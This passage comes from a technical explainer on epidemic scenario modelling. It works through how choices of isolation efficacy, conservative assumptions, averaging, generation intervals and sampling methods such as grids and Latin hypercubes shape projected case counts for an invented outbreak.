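In the ideal set, isolation begins after 20% of a patient's infectiousness has passed and stops all the rest. Neither the share of patients isolated nor the share of infectiousness prevented is 100%, because some patients never come forward and nobody enters a ward at the moment of infection. In the optimistic set, health workers find fewer patients and isolate them after 30% of their infectiousness has passed. The conservative value of 60% for infectiousness prevented could mean that isolation begins after 25% has passed and then stops 80% of the remainder.

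Only the ideal set exceeds the control threshold of 60%, and case counts differ far more between the sets than the values of E do. Isolation could control this outbreak in principle, but the outbreak would keep growing under a programme that performs well by ordinary standards. Officials who saw only the ideal set might conclude that isolation alone was enough.

Whether these labels are right depends on the evidence. If 20% of a patient's infectiousness occurs before isolation, the West African estimates imply that isolation prevented about 46% of a patient's transmission in Guinea and Sierra Leone and 35% in Liberia, ignoring the extra time that isolated patients stayed infectious. By these estimates, the conservative value of 60% is too high to be conservative. Replacing it with Liberia's 35% lowers E from 30% to about 18% and raises Re to 2.06. Modellers can easily miss this kind of error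 if they choose the three sets of values before looking at the evidence.

### How extreme values compound

The conservative set assumes pessimistic values for two inputs at once. If each input has a 10% chance of being as bad as assumed, and the two are independent, both will be that bad only 1% of the time. A third independent input chosen in the same way would reduce the chance to 0.1%.

When an analyst sets several inputs conservatively, the result can be more conservative than any of them. Risk analysts call this "compounded conservatism" or "creeping safety". In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) considers a risk that is the product of several independent inputs. If the analyst sets every input at its 90th percentile, the result lies beyond the 90th percentile of the risk, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. A reader who sees that each value is "a one-in-ten bad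 case" may wrongly assume that the result is one too.

The chance that E falls to 30% or below is higher than 1%, because E can also fall that far when one input is very poor and the other is ordinary. For example, isolating 40% of cases and preventing 75% of their transmission also gives 30%. Bogen works with lognormal inputs, for which the calculation is simple. If two such inputs are independent and equally uncertain, their product has about a 3.5% chance of being at or below the product of their 10th percentiles. To find the value that E has a 10% chance of falling to or below, the modeller would set each input at about its 18th percentile.

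Correlation between the inputs makes the corner set, which combines their worst values, more or less likely. The table uses the same lognormal assumptions, with correlation measured between the logarithms of the inputs.

| Correlation | Chance that both inputs are as bad as assumed | Chance that E is as low as assumed |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

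A positive correlation is likely when one cause affects the whole response. Munday and colleagues point out that violent conflict or flooding can hinder, interrupt or reverse efforts to contain Ebola. If fighting closes the roads, health workers find fewer patients and reach them later, so both inputs worsen together. The corner set then describes a recognisable situation, which the modeller can label "access lost" instead of presenting it as a coincidence.

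The correlation can also be negative. A programme with a fixed number of nurses might isolate more patients by supervising each of them less closely, which would prevent less transmission per patient. The conservative combination (both values low) and the ideal combination (both values high) are then less likely than they would be if the two values were independent.

Replacing the corner sets with random draws does not remove the problem. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments (1995)* describes worst-case analysis as strongly biased, but warns that random sampling can give overly optimistic conclusions if the analyst doesn't know how the inputs are correlated. Software that draws the two isolation inputs separately treats them as uncorrelated, even if the modeller didn't intend this.

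Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, examined simple products and five published simulation analyses, and found that compounding had a dramatic effect in some cases and a less notable one in others. The effect is small when one input accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. If the share isolated in the invented outbreak were known from hospital records, only the other input would be uncertain, and its 10% value would give the 10% value of E.

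Compounding does no harm in the ideal set, because that set is only a bound. The optimistic and conservative sets are meant to be plausible, so the modeller should either decide how likely the value of E needs to be and choose inputs that produce such a value, or explain what would make several inputs favourable or unfavourable at the same time.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

In the running example, the "conservative" scenario assumes a weak intervention and so predicts high case counts. This guards against relying on an intervention that may work less well than expected. Other writers use "conservative" for a scenario that assumes a mild epidemic and so predicts low case counts, to avoid exaggerating the threat.

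Risk assessors often use "conservative" to mean protective. The US National Academies report that some committee members thought the Environmental Protection Agency should prefer default assumptions that are plausible and "conservative", meaning that they tend to safeguard public health when the science is uncertain. In an epidemic model, that usually means assuming high transmission and a weak intervention.

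In economic arguments, the meaning of "conservative" can change within a page. In a revised version of their report on indoor air, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities give a "conservative" cost of $120 billion to $420 billion for upgrading all public buildings in the United States, and a "conservative" value of $100 billion for cutting the risk of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 by 1%. A cautious estimate is normally high for a cost and low for a benefit, so the reader has to work out the direction for each figure.

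Using both meanings in one parameter set can make their effects cancel out. Suppose a modeller combines the conservative E of 30% with a "conservative" R0 of 1.8 instead of 2.5. Re is then 1.8 × 0.7 = 1.26, so the projected growth per generation is almost the same as in the optimistic set with the original R0, where Re is 1.28.

Each scenario label should include its direction wherever it appears, for example "conservative about isolation: E = 30%, high case counts". If R0 also varies, it should have its own label.

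### An ideal value without population trials: indoor air

Mass disinfection of indoor air shows how modellers can produce an ideal value for an intervention that nobody has tried on a whole population. In the first version of their report, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimated that it would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%. They multiplied three figures:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684.

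The calculation uses the share of transmission that happens indoors, the share that happens in public spaces such as offices, schools and restaurants, and the reduction in transmission that "ideal adoption" of ventilation, filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light would achieve in those spaces. The researchers treated the three as independent and called the calculation extremely rough.

The 80% has the weakest basis. According to a footnote, researchers estimated early in the COVID-19 pandemic that about 10% of cases caused around 80% of new infections. This implied a large role for public settings, and the report used the 80% directly because it had no better estimate. But that figure describes how unevenly people transmit the virus, not how much transmission happens in public. If only half of transmission happens in public spaces, the same calculation gives 43%.

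Even the ideal value would not control measles by itself. With the report's R0 of 20, a 68% cut leaves Re at 6.4. The report's target was a 98% cut, which would lower Re to 0.4. It counted air disinfection as about 29% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale and left the rest to other measures, such as better protective equipment.

After expert reviewers asked for confidence intervals on the key estimates, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities replaced the single figure with a range of 30% to 75% and a median of 52.5%. They also described parts of the earlier version as misphrased, misleading or mathematically underspecified. The new estimate applies to respiratory illnesses in general and to disinfecting all public buildings in the United States.

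The revised range still assumes ideal adoption, so 75%, 52.5% and 30% are not suitable as the ideal, optimistic and conservative values. All three describe a complete rollout and differ only in how well it works. A conservative scenario would also need to assume lower coverage, which might bring its value well below 30%. For a disease with an R0 of 2.5, the range includes the 60% threshold, so even a complete rollout might not stop the outbreak.

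The Australian trial provides a partial check on the 90% figure. Its 9% reduction is not directly comparable because it covers all respiratory infections among residents, including those caught in their own rooms, which had no appliances. But if the appliances cut transmission in the common areas by 90%, a 9% overall reduction would mean that only about 10% of infections happened there. Even a 23% reduction, the favourable end of the confidence interval, would imply only about 26%. Either the common areas accounted for a small part of transmission or the appliances achieved much less than 90%, although people moving between treated and untreated zones could also have hidden some of the benefit.

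A reader of the revised report doubted its highest estimates for ultraviolet light, partly because they seemed to come from computer models and from coronaviruses, which are unusually easy to inactivate. The reply confirmed that all the report's estimates came from the virus that causes COVID-19 or from tuberculosis, which is also quite susceptible. An ideal value based on these estimates might be too high for a pathogen that is harder to inactivate.

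The helios model, from MRC-IDE, a software group at Imperial College London, uses three efficacy values instead of one. It simulates individuals who move between households, schools, workplaces and leisure venues, and it adds far-UVC lamps everywhere except households. Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates pathogens but barely penetrates human skin. The modellers set efficacy at 40%, 60% or 80% and varied coverage from 0% to 80% of the floor area in steps of ten percentage points. They placed the lamps either at random or in the riskiest locations, and ran each combination 25 times for an influenza-like and a SARS-CoV-2-like pathogen.

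These are also round numbers, but the grid varies lamp efficacy separately from coverage, the share of places with lamps. At 10% coverage and 80% efficacy, random placement cut annual infections with an established influenza-like pathogen by 8.8%, and placement in the riskiest locations cut them by 15.8%. For the SARS-CoV-2-like pathogen, the figures were 3.7% and 5.5%. The lamps prevented a larger share of infections with the less transmissible pathogen, so assuming a mild epidemic is not conservative when the result is a percentage reduction.

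The helios modellers also compared their results with a simple product of coverage, efficacy and the share of transmission outside households, the same kind of calculation that produced the 68%. This product estimates the reduction in transmission rather than in infections. It came close to the modelled reduction in infections for the SARS-CoV-2-like pathogen but substantially underestimated it for the influenza-like pathogen.

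No combination in the grid prevented an epidemic of the SARS-CoV-2-like pathogen, which has an R0 of 2.5. Preventing one would be difficult with random placement. If coverage and efficacy are both 80%, the lamps stop 64% of transmission outside households, so E can exceed the 60% threshold only if households account for less than about 6% of all transmission.

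## How equal steps in efficacy become unequal case counts

Suppose the invented outbreak has 400 current cases when the isolation programme starts, and the generation interval is 15 days. A 90-day projection then covers six generations. If R0 stays fixed at 2.5, each generation has Re times as many cases as the one before, so

new cases = 400 × (Re + Re² + Re³ + Re⁴ + Re⁵ + Re⁶).

The table gives the new cases in each generation for the three sets.

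| Day | Ideal (E = 72%, Re = 0.70) | Optimistic (E = 49%, Re = 1.275) | Conservative (E = 30%, Re = 1.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 280 | 510 | 700 |
| 30 | 196 | 650 | 1,225 |
| 45 | 137 | 829 | 2,144 |
| 60 | 96 | 1,057 | 3,752 |
| 75 | 67 | 1,348 | 6,565 |
| 90 | 47 | 1,718 | 11,489 |
| Total | 823 | 6,112 | 25,875 |

The formula for a geometric series gives a check. The sum in brackets equals Re(Re⁶ - 1)/(Re - 1). For the conservative set, this is 1.75 × 27.72 / 0.75 = 64.7, and 400 × 64.7 is about 25,900.

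The sets are spaced fairly evenly in E but not in cases. Going from the ideal to the optimistic set lowers E by 23 percentage points and adds about 5,300 cases. Going from the optimistic to the conservative set lowers E by only 19 points and adds about 19,800.

These totals are averages over many simulation runs. Chance affects them less than it would affect an outbreak that starts from one case. Even with very uneven transmission (a k of 0.5), the conservative total would have a standard deviation of about 11% of its mean, much smaller than the gaps between the sets.

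### Why the steps are unequal

Exactly equal steps in E show the pattern more clearly. The next table uses the same 400 cases and 90 days.

| E | Re | New cases in 90 days | Added by the last ten-point drop in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.75 | 990 | |
| 60% | 1.00 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 5,600 | 3,200 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 12,500 | 6,800 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 25,900 | 13,400 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 50,400 | 24,500 |

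Each ten-point drop in E raises Re by 0.25 but roughly doubles the number of cases. The effect compounds because the higher Re applies in every generation, so the number of cases in the sixth generation is proportional to Re⁶.

An extra percentage point of E therefore prevents about 75 cases in the ideal set, 500 in the optimistic set and 1,800 in the conservative set. Each reduction is 7% to 9% of its set's total. So improving a poor programme by one point prevents far more cases than improving a good one by the same amount, though it may also cost more.

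The 90-day counts change smoothly across the control threshold of 60%. An outbreak with an E of 58% looks much like one with an E of 62% for the first few months, and the two diverge only later. In the ideal set, the only one above the threshold, the total cannot exceed about 930 new cases (400 × 0.70/0.30), however long the projection runs. In the other two sets, the outbreak is still growing on day 90.

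### Longer horizons and later starts

Because growth compounds, the length of the projection determines how far apart the scenarios appear.

| Horizon | Ideal | Optimistic | Conservative | Conservative ÷ ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 480 | 1,200 | 1,900 | 4 |
| 60 days | 710 | 3,000 | 7,800 | 11 |
| 90 days | 820 | 6,100 | 25,900 | 31 |
| 120 days | 880 | 11,100 | 81,200 | 92 |

If a modeller shows officials only the first month, they could conclude that the quality of the programme hardly matters, even though the same assumptions produce large differences by the fourth month. The fourth-month figures are the largest but also the least reliable, because people will probably have changed their behaviour by then.

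A late start has a similar effect. While officials wait, cases multiply by R0 in each generation. For an R0 of 2.5, *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at 2.5 times after one generation, 6.3 times after two and 15.6 times after three. If the programme then runs for its usual six generations, every case count and the gap between any two sets are higher by the same factor.

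Officials more often ask about case counts by a fixed date, which complicates the comparison. The table shows total new cases by day 90 when the programme starts late and transmission continues unchecked until it starts.

| Start | Ideal | Optimistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 820 | 6,100 | 25,900 |
| Day 15 | 2,900 | 12,000 | 37,000 |
| Day 30 | 7,900 | 22,500 | 52,400 |

The gap between the ideal and conservative sets grows from about 25,100 cases to 44,400, but the ratio falls from 31 to 7, because a late programme has less time to make a difference. By day 90, there are more cases under an ideal programme that starts a month late than under an optimistic one that starts on time. By day 120 there are fewer, because the ideal programme is shrinking the outbreak and the optimistic one isn't. If a team could start a fairly good programme now but couldn't improve it later,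 it should therefore be wary of waiting a month for a better one.

Delay also greatly increases case counts in models of real outbreaks. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) describes a CDC model of the West African epidemic in which the share of patients in treatment units rises from 10% to 70% over 90 days. When the increase started on 23 September 2014, the epidemic peaked at 1,335 new cases a day. Starting 30 days later raised the peak to 4,178, and waiting another 30 days gave 10,184 a day by the end of the modelled period. These roughly threefold increases are about what simple compounding would produce, since cases in the two modelled countries were doubling about every 20 days, or growing 2.8-fold every 30 days.

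In the 2026 Bundibugyo projections, assuming more deaths at the start had much the same effect as assuming a later response. Mooring and colleagues projected that, with 70% of patients isolated, there would be at least 10,000 cases in 6% of runs if 50 people had died by 24 May, and in 42% if 200 had.

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the outbreak is growing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* cites evidence that locking down a week before 23 March 2020 would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. If deaths are proportional to infections at the start of the lockdown, that reduction implies that infections were doubling about once a week.

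### The generation interval also affects the gap

The running example assumes that every infection occurs exactly 15 days after the one that caused it. Real intervals vary, and some short ones allow an epidemic to grow faster than it would if every interval were 15 days. In the SIR model, the intervals follow an exponential distribution. With a mean of 15 days, infections grow in proportion to e^((Re - 1)t/15), where Re is the reproduction number and t is time in days. Contreras and colleagues point out that this matches generation-by-generation growth only when Re is close to 1.

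With the same 400 cases, the same three values of Re and the same mean interval, the SIR version gives about 780, 7,800 and 83,100 new infections in 90 days. The ideal figure barely changes, but the conservative one more than triples from 25,900. The conservative figure therefore depends on the assumption about timing as well as on an E of 30%. That assumption matters most in the conservative scenario because the outbreak grows fastest there.

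### Large reductions without control: Liberia in 2014

An intervention can prevent most of the projected cases and still fail to control an outbreak. In *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola*, Rivers, Lofgren and colleagues (2014) fitted a compartmental model to reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone, then simulated the period from October to the end of the year 250 times. They estimated a baseline reproduction number of 2.22 for Liberia, with 1.35 from community transmission, 0.53 from funerals and 0.35 from hospitals (these sum to 2.23 because of rounding).

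They tested two sets of improvements, alone and together. Better contact tracing raised the share of patients who reached hospital from 51% to 80%, 90% or 100%, and got them there 25% sooner. Better infection control cut transmission in hospitals by 25%, 50% or 75% and eliminated infections from the bodies of patients who died there.

| Scenario for Liberia | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.22 |
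| 80%, 90% or 100% of patients traced and hospitalised | 2.11, 2.01 or 1.89 |
| Hospital transmission cut by 25%, 50% or 75% | 2.13, 2.05 or 1.96 |
| 100% hospitalised and hospital transmission cut by 75% | 1.72 |

Even the most optimistic combination only lowered the reproduction number from 2.22 to 1.72, a population effectiveness of about 23%. Controlling the outbreak would have required 55%. Rivers and colleagues still projected more than 165,000 fewer cases by the end of the year, which they describe as a tenfold reduction.

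The tenfold figure is approximate. The median baseline counts for the three sources of infection add up to about 175,000, so preventing 165,000 cases would be more than a tenfold reduction. The two reproduction numbers don't fully explain the result either. In the arithmetic used for the invented outbreak, lowering Re from 2.22 to 1.72 cuts cumulative cases less than fourfold over six generations, and a tenfold cut takes about ten generations. Whatever the exact figure, a modest cut in transmission prevented a very large number of projected cases, and the epidemic was still growing at the end of the year.

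The reproduction number shows that the epidemic would have kept growing even with full contact tracing and good infection control, though someone who saw only the case counts might have concluded that these measures would nearly end it. Rivers and colleagues warned that the response would need sustained support, partly because the public might see no clear sign of improvement. They also described the interventions as technically feasible but not necessarily socially feasible, and the measures did not stop the epidemic by the end of the year in any of their model's scenarios.

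### Why the middle scenario is not the average outcome

When several values of E are plausible, a modeller might average them and run the model once. In the invented outbreak, the mean of 72%, 49% and 30% is 50.3%. Re is then 1.24, and the model projects about 5,500 new cases. But the mean of the three separate projections is

(823 + 6,112 + 25,875) / 3 = 10,937,

or about twice as many.

This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values at several points is higher than its value at the average of those points. The curve of cases against E bends upwards during early growth, because losing ten points of E adds more cases than gaining ten points removes. The conservative set contributes 79% of the mean. The modeller would have to set E at about 42% to get 10,937 cases from a single run.

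The optimistic set gives 6,112 cases, which is also far below the mean. A lower E always means more cases during this period, so the set with the middle efficacy also has the middle case count, which is the median if the three sets are equally likely. The median is useful for planning around a number that the outbreak is as likely to exceed as not, while the mean is needed to calculate the expected cost of treatment at a fixed amount per patient.

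Both figures also depend on how the modeller weights the scenarios, and equal weighting gives the ideal set a generous share. If the ideal set's weight falls to 10% and the other two sets get 45% each, the mean rises to about 14,500 cases.

The size of the error from averaging grows with time. *Kinetic modelling of epidemic dynamics* (2021) works through a case in which the transmission rate in an SIR model is equally likely to lie anywhere within a distance α of its central value. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone is susceptible, the mean number of infectious people exceeds the number at the central value by a factor of

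sinh(αt)/(αt),

where t is time and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This factor is always above 1. Suppose the infectious period averages 15 days and Re could be up to 0.5 higher or lower than its central value. The mean is then 1.2 times the central projection after 30 days, 1.8 times after 60 days and 3.3 times after 90 days.

Uncertainty about the starting number of cases doesn't have this effect. If the invented outbreak is equally likely to have 200 or 600 current cases, the mean projection is the same as for 400, because doubling the starting number doubles every later count. A modeller can therefore replace an uncertain starting number with its mean if only the average count matters, but should not do the same with E.

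### When susceptible people run out

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that almost everyone remains susceptible, which stops being true in a large enough outbreak. Mooring and colleagues made the same assumption because the affected communities were large compared with the projected outbreaks, but they warned that their model could give unrealistically high case counts over longer periods.

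If the invented outbreak occurs in a city of 100,000 people, all susceptible except the 400 current cases, the number of people left to infect shrinks with each generation. Accounting for this gives about 810 new cases in 90 days in the ideal scenario, 5,600 in the optimistic and 20,100 in the conservative. The gap between the ideal and conservative totals narrows because the conservative total falls by 22% and the ideal total by only 2%.

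If the epidemic runs until it ends, the final-size equations given earlier for vaccines take a simpler form, in which z is the share of people who eventually become infected:

z = 1 - e^(-Re z).

The right-hand side is 1 minus the probability that a person escapes infection. When a share z of the population has been infectious, each person has had, on average, Re × z contacts that could infect them. If those contacts occur at random, the chance of having none is e^(-Re z). The equation assumes that everyone starts susceptible and that the intervention stays at the same strength until the epidemic ends.

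The modeller can solve the equation by guessing a value of z, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with each result until the value stops changing. For the conservative set, a guess of 0.50 gives 0.58, then 0.64, 0.67 and eventually 0.71. The solutions are about 0% for the ideal set, 40% for the optimistic set and 71% for the conservative set.

Equal steps in E are again unequal in cases, but the pattern is different from the one during early growth.

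| E | Re | Share eventually infected | Percentage points added by the last drop in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 0% | |
| 50% | 1.25 | 37% | 37 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 58% | 21 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 71% | 13 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 80% | 8 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 85% | 6 |
| 0% | 2.50 | 89% | 4 |

The largest changes in case counts came at the lowest values of E over 90 days, but they come just below the control threshold over the whole epidemic. Raising E from 0% to 10% prevents few infections in the long run, because most people would still become infected, only later. Raising it from 50% to 60% prevents an epidemic that would have infected more than a third of the population.

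The averaging error changes too. The mean E of 50.3% gives a final size of 36%, and the mean of the three final sizes is 37%, so a single run at the average E gives almost the same result. If all the plausible values are well below the threshold, the error reverses. For E values of 50%, 30% and 10%, the mean final size is about 65%, but the average E gives 71%. Using an average E therefore underestimates cases during early growth, but can overestimate them when most people become infected under every set.

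The final-size equation also treats everyone as equally susceptible. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a fixed mean susceptibility, the epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. When susceptibility varies, the most susceptible people tend to become infected first, so those who remain are harder to infect. The 40% and 71% figures are therefore upper bounds, but only if the ordinary mean is held fixed. A uniform model that instead matches the average exposure people can withstand before infection may project a much smaller epidemic than the varied population would have.

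### If the programme stops

Few programmes run until an epidemic ends. If isolation in the city of 100,000 stopped after 90 days and no longer reduced Re, the epidemic would eventually infect about 88% to 89% of people under all three sets. The total would be slightly higher under the ideal set than under the other two, because it would leave the most people susceptible at that point. The differences in case counts on day 90 would therefore be postponed infections, which is still useful if a vaccine or more hospital beds will be available by the time they occur.

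A stronger temporary measure can do worse than a weaker one, as in Epiverse-TRACE's simulated closures. Morgan, Woolhouse and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control*, used an SIR model based loosely on the UK, with an R0 of 2.8 and milder measures that had already cut transmission by 30%. Without further restrictions, the epidemic infected 79% of people, and 14.6% were infectious at the peak. They then added a single 12-week period of severe restrictions. When the strength of these restrictions was constant, a further 28% cut in transmission lowered the peak most, and a further 23% cut lowered the total infected most. Much stronger restrictions suppressed the first wave but left enough susceptible people for a large second one, and extending them only delayed that wave.

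The best strength depended on when the restrictions started and how they were phased in and out, so this result is not a good reason to aim for a moderate effect. Morgan and colleagues also found that restrictions that were too strong were safer than ones that were too weak when the ideal strength was unknown. They call the optimal interventions fragile and suggest that governments choose ones that still work reasonably well when the timing or strength is wrong. In efficacy scenarios, a temporary programme needs an end date in every set, and the projection should run long enough to show any second wave. Otherwise the ideal set may look better than it is.

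### How uncertainty changes the benefit of each vaccination

Uncertainty affects the estimated benefit of an intervention as well as the number of cases. Wu and Fu (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this in a simulated population of 1,000 people, with one initial case and a time limit of ten infectious periods. They varied the reproduction number without vaccination from 2 to 4 and the share of people immunised from 1% to 99%, and ran 10,000 simulations for each estimate.

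When they treated both values as known, one more vaccination prevented about 1.4 to 1.5 infections in the most favourable region, where the reproduction number was near 3 and about 20% of people were immune. The figure is above 1 because vaccinating a person also protects people they would have infected. When the reproduction number was high and few people were immune, one more vaccination prevented about one infection, with no indirect benefit.

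Wu and Fu then replaced the known values with probability distributions that had the same means. The reproduction number had a standard deviation of about 32% of its mean. The number of infections prevented per vaccination fell to between 0.8 and 1.2. The highest number of infections prevented per contact avoided roughly halved from about 0.06.

The benefit fell because vaccination prevents the most infections within a fairly narrow range of conditions. If transmission is lower than expected, the outbreak may die out anyway, and if it is much higher, many of the people whom a vaccinated person would have infected catch the disease from someone else. Averaging over these possibilities lowers the peak benefit and adds some benefit in conditions where there would be almost none if the model's values were known.

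Early in an outbreak in a large population, uncertainty about E can strengthen the case for improving the programme. In the invented outbreak, where susceptible people are still plentiful, one extra point of E prevents about 450 cases if E is known to be 50.3%, but about 790 on average if the three sets are equally likely. In a small population where the epidemic may run its course within the time limit, the saturation that Wu and Fu describe can outweigh this effect.

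They also found that it can be best to give more doses even when each dose brings less benefit. They looked for the level of vaccination that minimised the combined cost of infections and vaccination, with each extra dose costing more as coverage rose. With a mean reproduction number of 5, the best coverage was up to 2 to 4 percentage points higher when the reproduction number was uncertain, or 20 to 40 more people out of 1,000. Coverage of 80% brings Re to 1 if the reproduction number is exactly 5, so a planner who is sure of that value gains little from vaccinating more people. But if the reproduction number could be higher, the planner has to allow for a large outbreak at that coverage.

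## Crossing the efficacy range with the other unknowns

So far the invented outbreak has had an R0 of 2.5. If R0 is 1.37 instead, the ideal, optimistic and conservative sets give Re values of 0.38, 0.70 and 0.96, so the outbreak shrinks under all three.

Both values of R0 are close to published estimates for Bundibugyo virus. According to the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) in *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), CDC's projections for the 2026 outbreak used a median R0 of 2.51. ECDC warned that the projections might be too high, because an estimate from an earlier outbreak in the same area was 1.37 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 2.02). Other estimates don't show whether they are. Epiforecasts, a modelling consortium, put R0 in the 2026 outbreak between 1.29 and 3.06. *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality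 Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) estimated a reproduction number of 1.55 before control measures took effect.

The table gives new cases over 90 days in the invented outbreak, again starting from 400 current cases.

| R0 | Ideal (E = 72%) | Optimistic (E = 49%) | Conservative (E = 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 250 | 820 | 2,100 |
| 2.5 | 820 | 6,100 | 25,900 |
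| 3.06 | 1,400 | 15,000 | 71,700 |

The full range is 250 to 71,700 cases, but officials who see only the middle row will think it is 820 to 25,900. In the conservative column, changing R0 multiplies the total by 35, slightly more than the 31-fold difference between the ideal and conservative sets in the middle row. A total of 820 cases appears in two cells, one for an ideal programme against an R0 of 2.5 and the other for a merely good programme against an R0 of 1.37, so a low count would not prove that the programme was excellent.

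A modeller facing several unknowns can vary one input at a time, run every combination of a few values of each input, or sample every input from a distribution.

### One input at a time

Suppose the modeller starts from the optimistic set with an R0 of 2.5, which gives 6,100 cases. Changing only E gives a range of 820 to 25,900, and changing only R0 gives 820 to 15,000. Changing one input at a time takes four extra projections and is easy to explain.

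But it leaves out what happens when both inputs are wrong together. The conservative E alone adds 19,800 cases to the baseline, and the high R0 alone adds 8,900. Together they give a total of 71,700 cases, compared with about 34,700 if the two increases were added to the baseline. The total is higher because each lost point of E adds more cases when R0 is higher.

Some modellers change each input by only 1% and record the percentage change in the result. *A Transmission Model for the Ecology of an Avian Blood Parasite* uses this method and calls it quick and simple, but warns that it explores only a small part of the possible values and requires some confidence in the inputs held fixed. In the invented outbreak, raising R0 by 1% or lowering E by 1% of its value adds about 4% to the optimistic total. This makes the two inputs look equally important, but the calculation ignores how uncertain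 each one is. Moving R0 from 2.5 to 1.37, for example, is a change of 45%, far larger than the 1% tested.

### Grids

A grid includes every combination of the chosen values, as in the table above. *Cruise Ship-Associated Andes Virus Cluster aboard MV Hondius, 2026* (2026) crosses three reproduction numbers (0.96, 1.19 and 2.12) with three assumptions about the situation when passengers boarded, for nine combinations. Mooring and colleagues crossed their four levels of isolation with three assumed death counts.

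Crossing three values for each of two inputs gives nine scenarios, but doing the same with five inputs gives 243. A computer may be able to run that many, but Runge and colleagues point out that the results are hard to interpret and communicate. Designers therefore have to pick a few inputs, either by testing a simplified model first or by judging which unknowns matter most.

Modellers can also run a selected part of the grid, which statisticians call a fractional factorial design. In December 2021 the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines projections from several modelling teams, considered three unknowns about the new Omicron variant: its severity, transmissibility and ability to escape immunity. Two values of each would have made eight scenarios. The Hub reduced them to four by pairing low transmissibility with high immune escape and high transmissibility with low immune escape.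 Because these two unknowns always change together, readers cannot separate their effects by comparing the four scenarios.

Runge and colleagues suggest using values at the ends of an 80% to 95% confidence interval to explore current uncertainty. Designers may choose more extreme values to look for possible surprises. Widely spaced values make differences easier to detect, but make it riskier to assume a straight line between them. In the conservative column, a straight line between R0 values of 1.37 and 2.5 gives about 14,000 cases at the midpoint, whereas the model gives 7,900.

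### Latin hypercube sampling

A grid with five values for each of ten inputs has almost ten million combinations. Latin hypercube sampling covers the whole range of every input with far fewer:

1. Give each input a probability distribution.
2. Divide each distribution into N intervals of equal probability.
3. Draw one value from each interval.
4. Shuffle each input's values separately, then combine them into N parameter sets.
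5. Run the model on each set, several times if it includes chance.

According to *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, this method needs fewer samples than simple random sampling for the same accuracy. *Modeling the burden of long COVID in California with quality adjusted life-years* gives the minimum number of samples as four-thirds of the number of inputs, but uses 1,000. *Drought dynamics explain once in a century yellow fever virus outbreak* also uses 1,000 samples, for 26 inputs, although the minimum by that rule would be 35.

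Here is a small sample for the invented outbreak, with N = 5. E ranges from 30% to 72% and R0 from 1.29 to 3.06, with every value in each range equally likely. For simplicity, each sampled value is the midpoint of its interval.

| Set | E | R0 | Re | New cases in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 2.18 | 1.43 | 10,100 |
| 2 | 43% | 1.47 | 0.84 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 51% | 2.88 | 1.41 | 9,500 |
| 4 | 59% | 1.82 | 0.74 | 950 |
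| 5 | 68% | 2.53 | 0.81 | 1,200 |

Each interval of E and each interval of R0 appears once. In a large sample from the same ranges, Re is below 1 in about 49% of the sets. Three scenarios cannot provide such a figure because they have no probabilities. With R0 fixed at 2.5, they would show only that one of the three programmes controls the outbreak.

However, the modeller has to choose a distribution for every input, and the reliability of the 49% depends on those choices. The 49% was calculated by assuming that E and R0 are independent and that an E of 30% is as likely as an E of 50%. A distribution can also be too narrow. CDC sampled transmissibility instead of fixing it, but half of its starting distribution for the average number of infections per case lay between 2.60 and 3.16. That average is slightly higher than R0, because the model cancels infections scheduled for after a patient's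 recovery, but the distribution is still narrow enough to give almost no weight to an R0 of 1.37.

### Partial rank correlation

The modeller can also use the results to see which inputs go with high case counts, but ordinary correlation can mislead in a small sample. In the five sets above, the rank correlation between R0 and cases is only 0.3, because the two highest values of R0 happen to be paired with fairly effective programmes.

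A partial rank correlation coefficient removes the influence of the other inputs. To calculate it for R0, the modeller replaces every value with its rank, from 1 to 5, then fits two straight lines to the ranks, one predicting R0 from E and the other predicting cases from E. The coefficient is the correlation between the two sets of errors. For R0 it is 0.94, much higher than 0.3. For E it is -0.98, and the minus sign means that cases fall as E rises.

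Five sets are too few for a real analysis, but the method needs almost nothing beyond the runs the modeller already has. It can rank dozens of inputs, so it is a good way to decide which ones to include in a grid. *Drought dynamics* treats an input as highly influential if its coefficient is at least 0.4 and statistically significant. However, that analysis varied every input by 10% in either direction, so the ranking doesn't reflect differences in how uncertain the inputs were.

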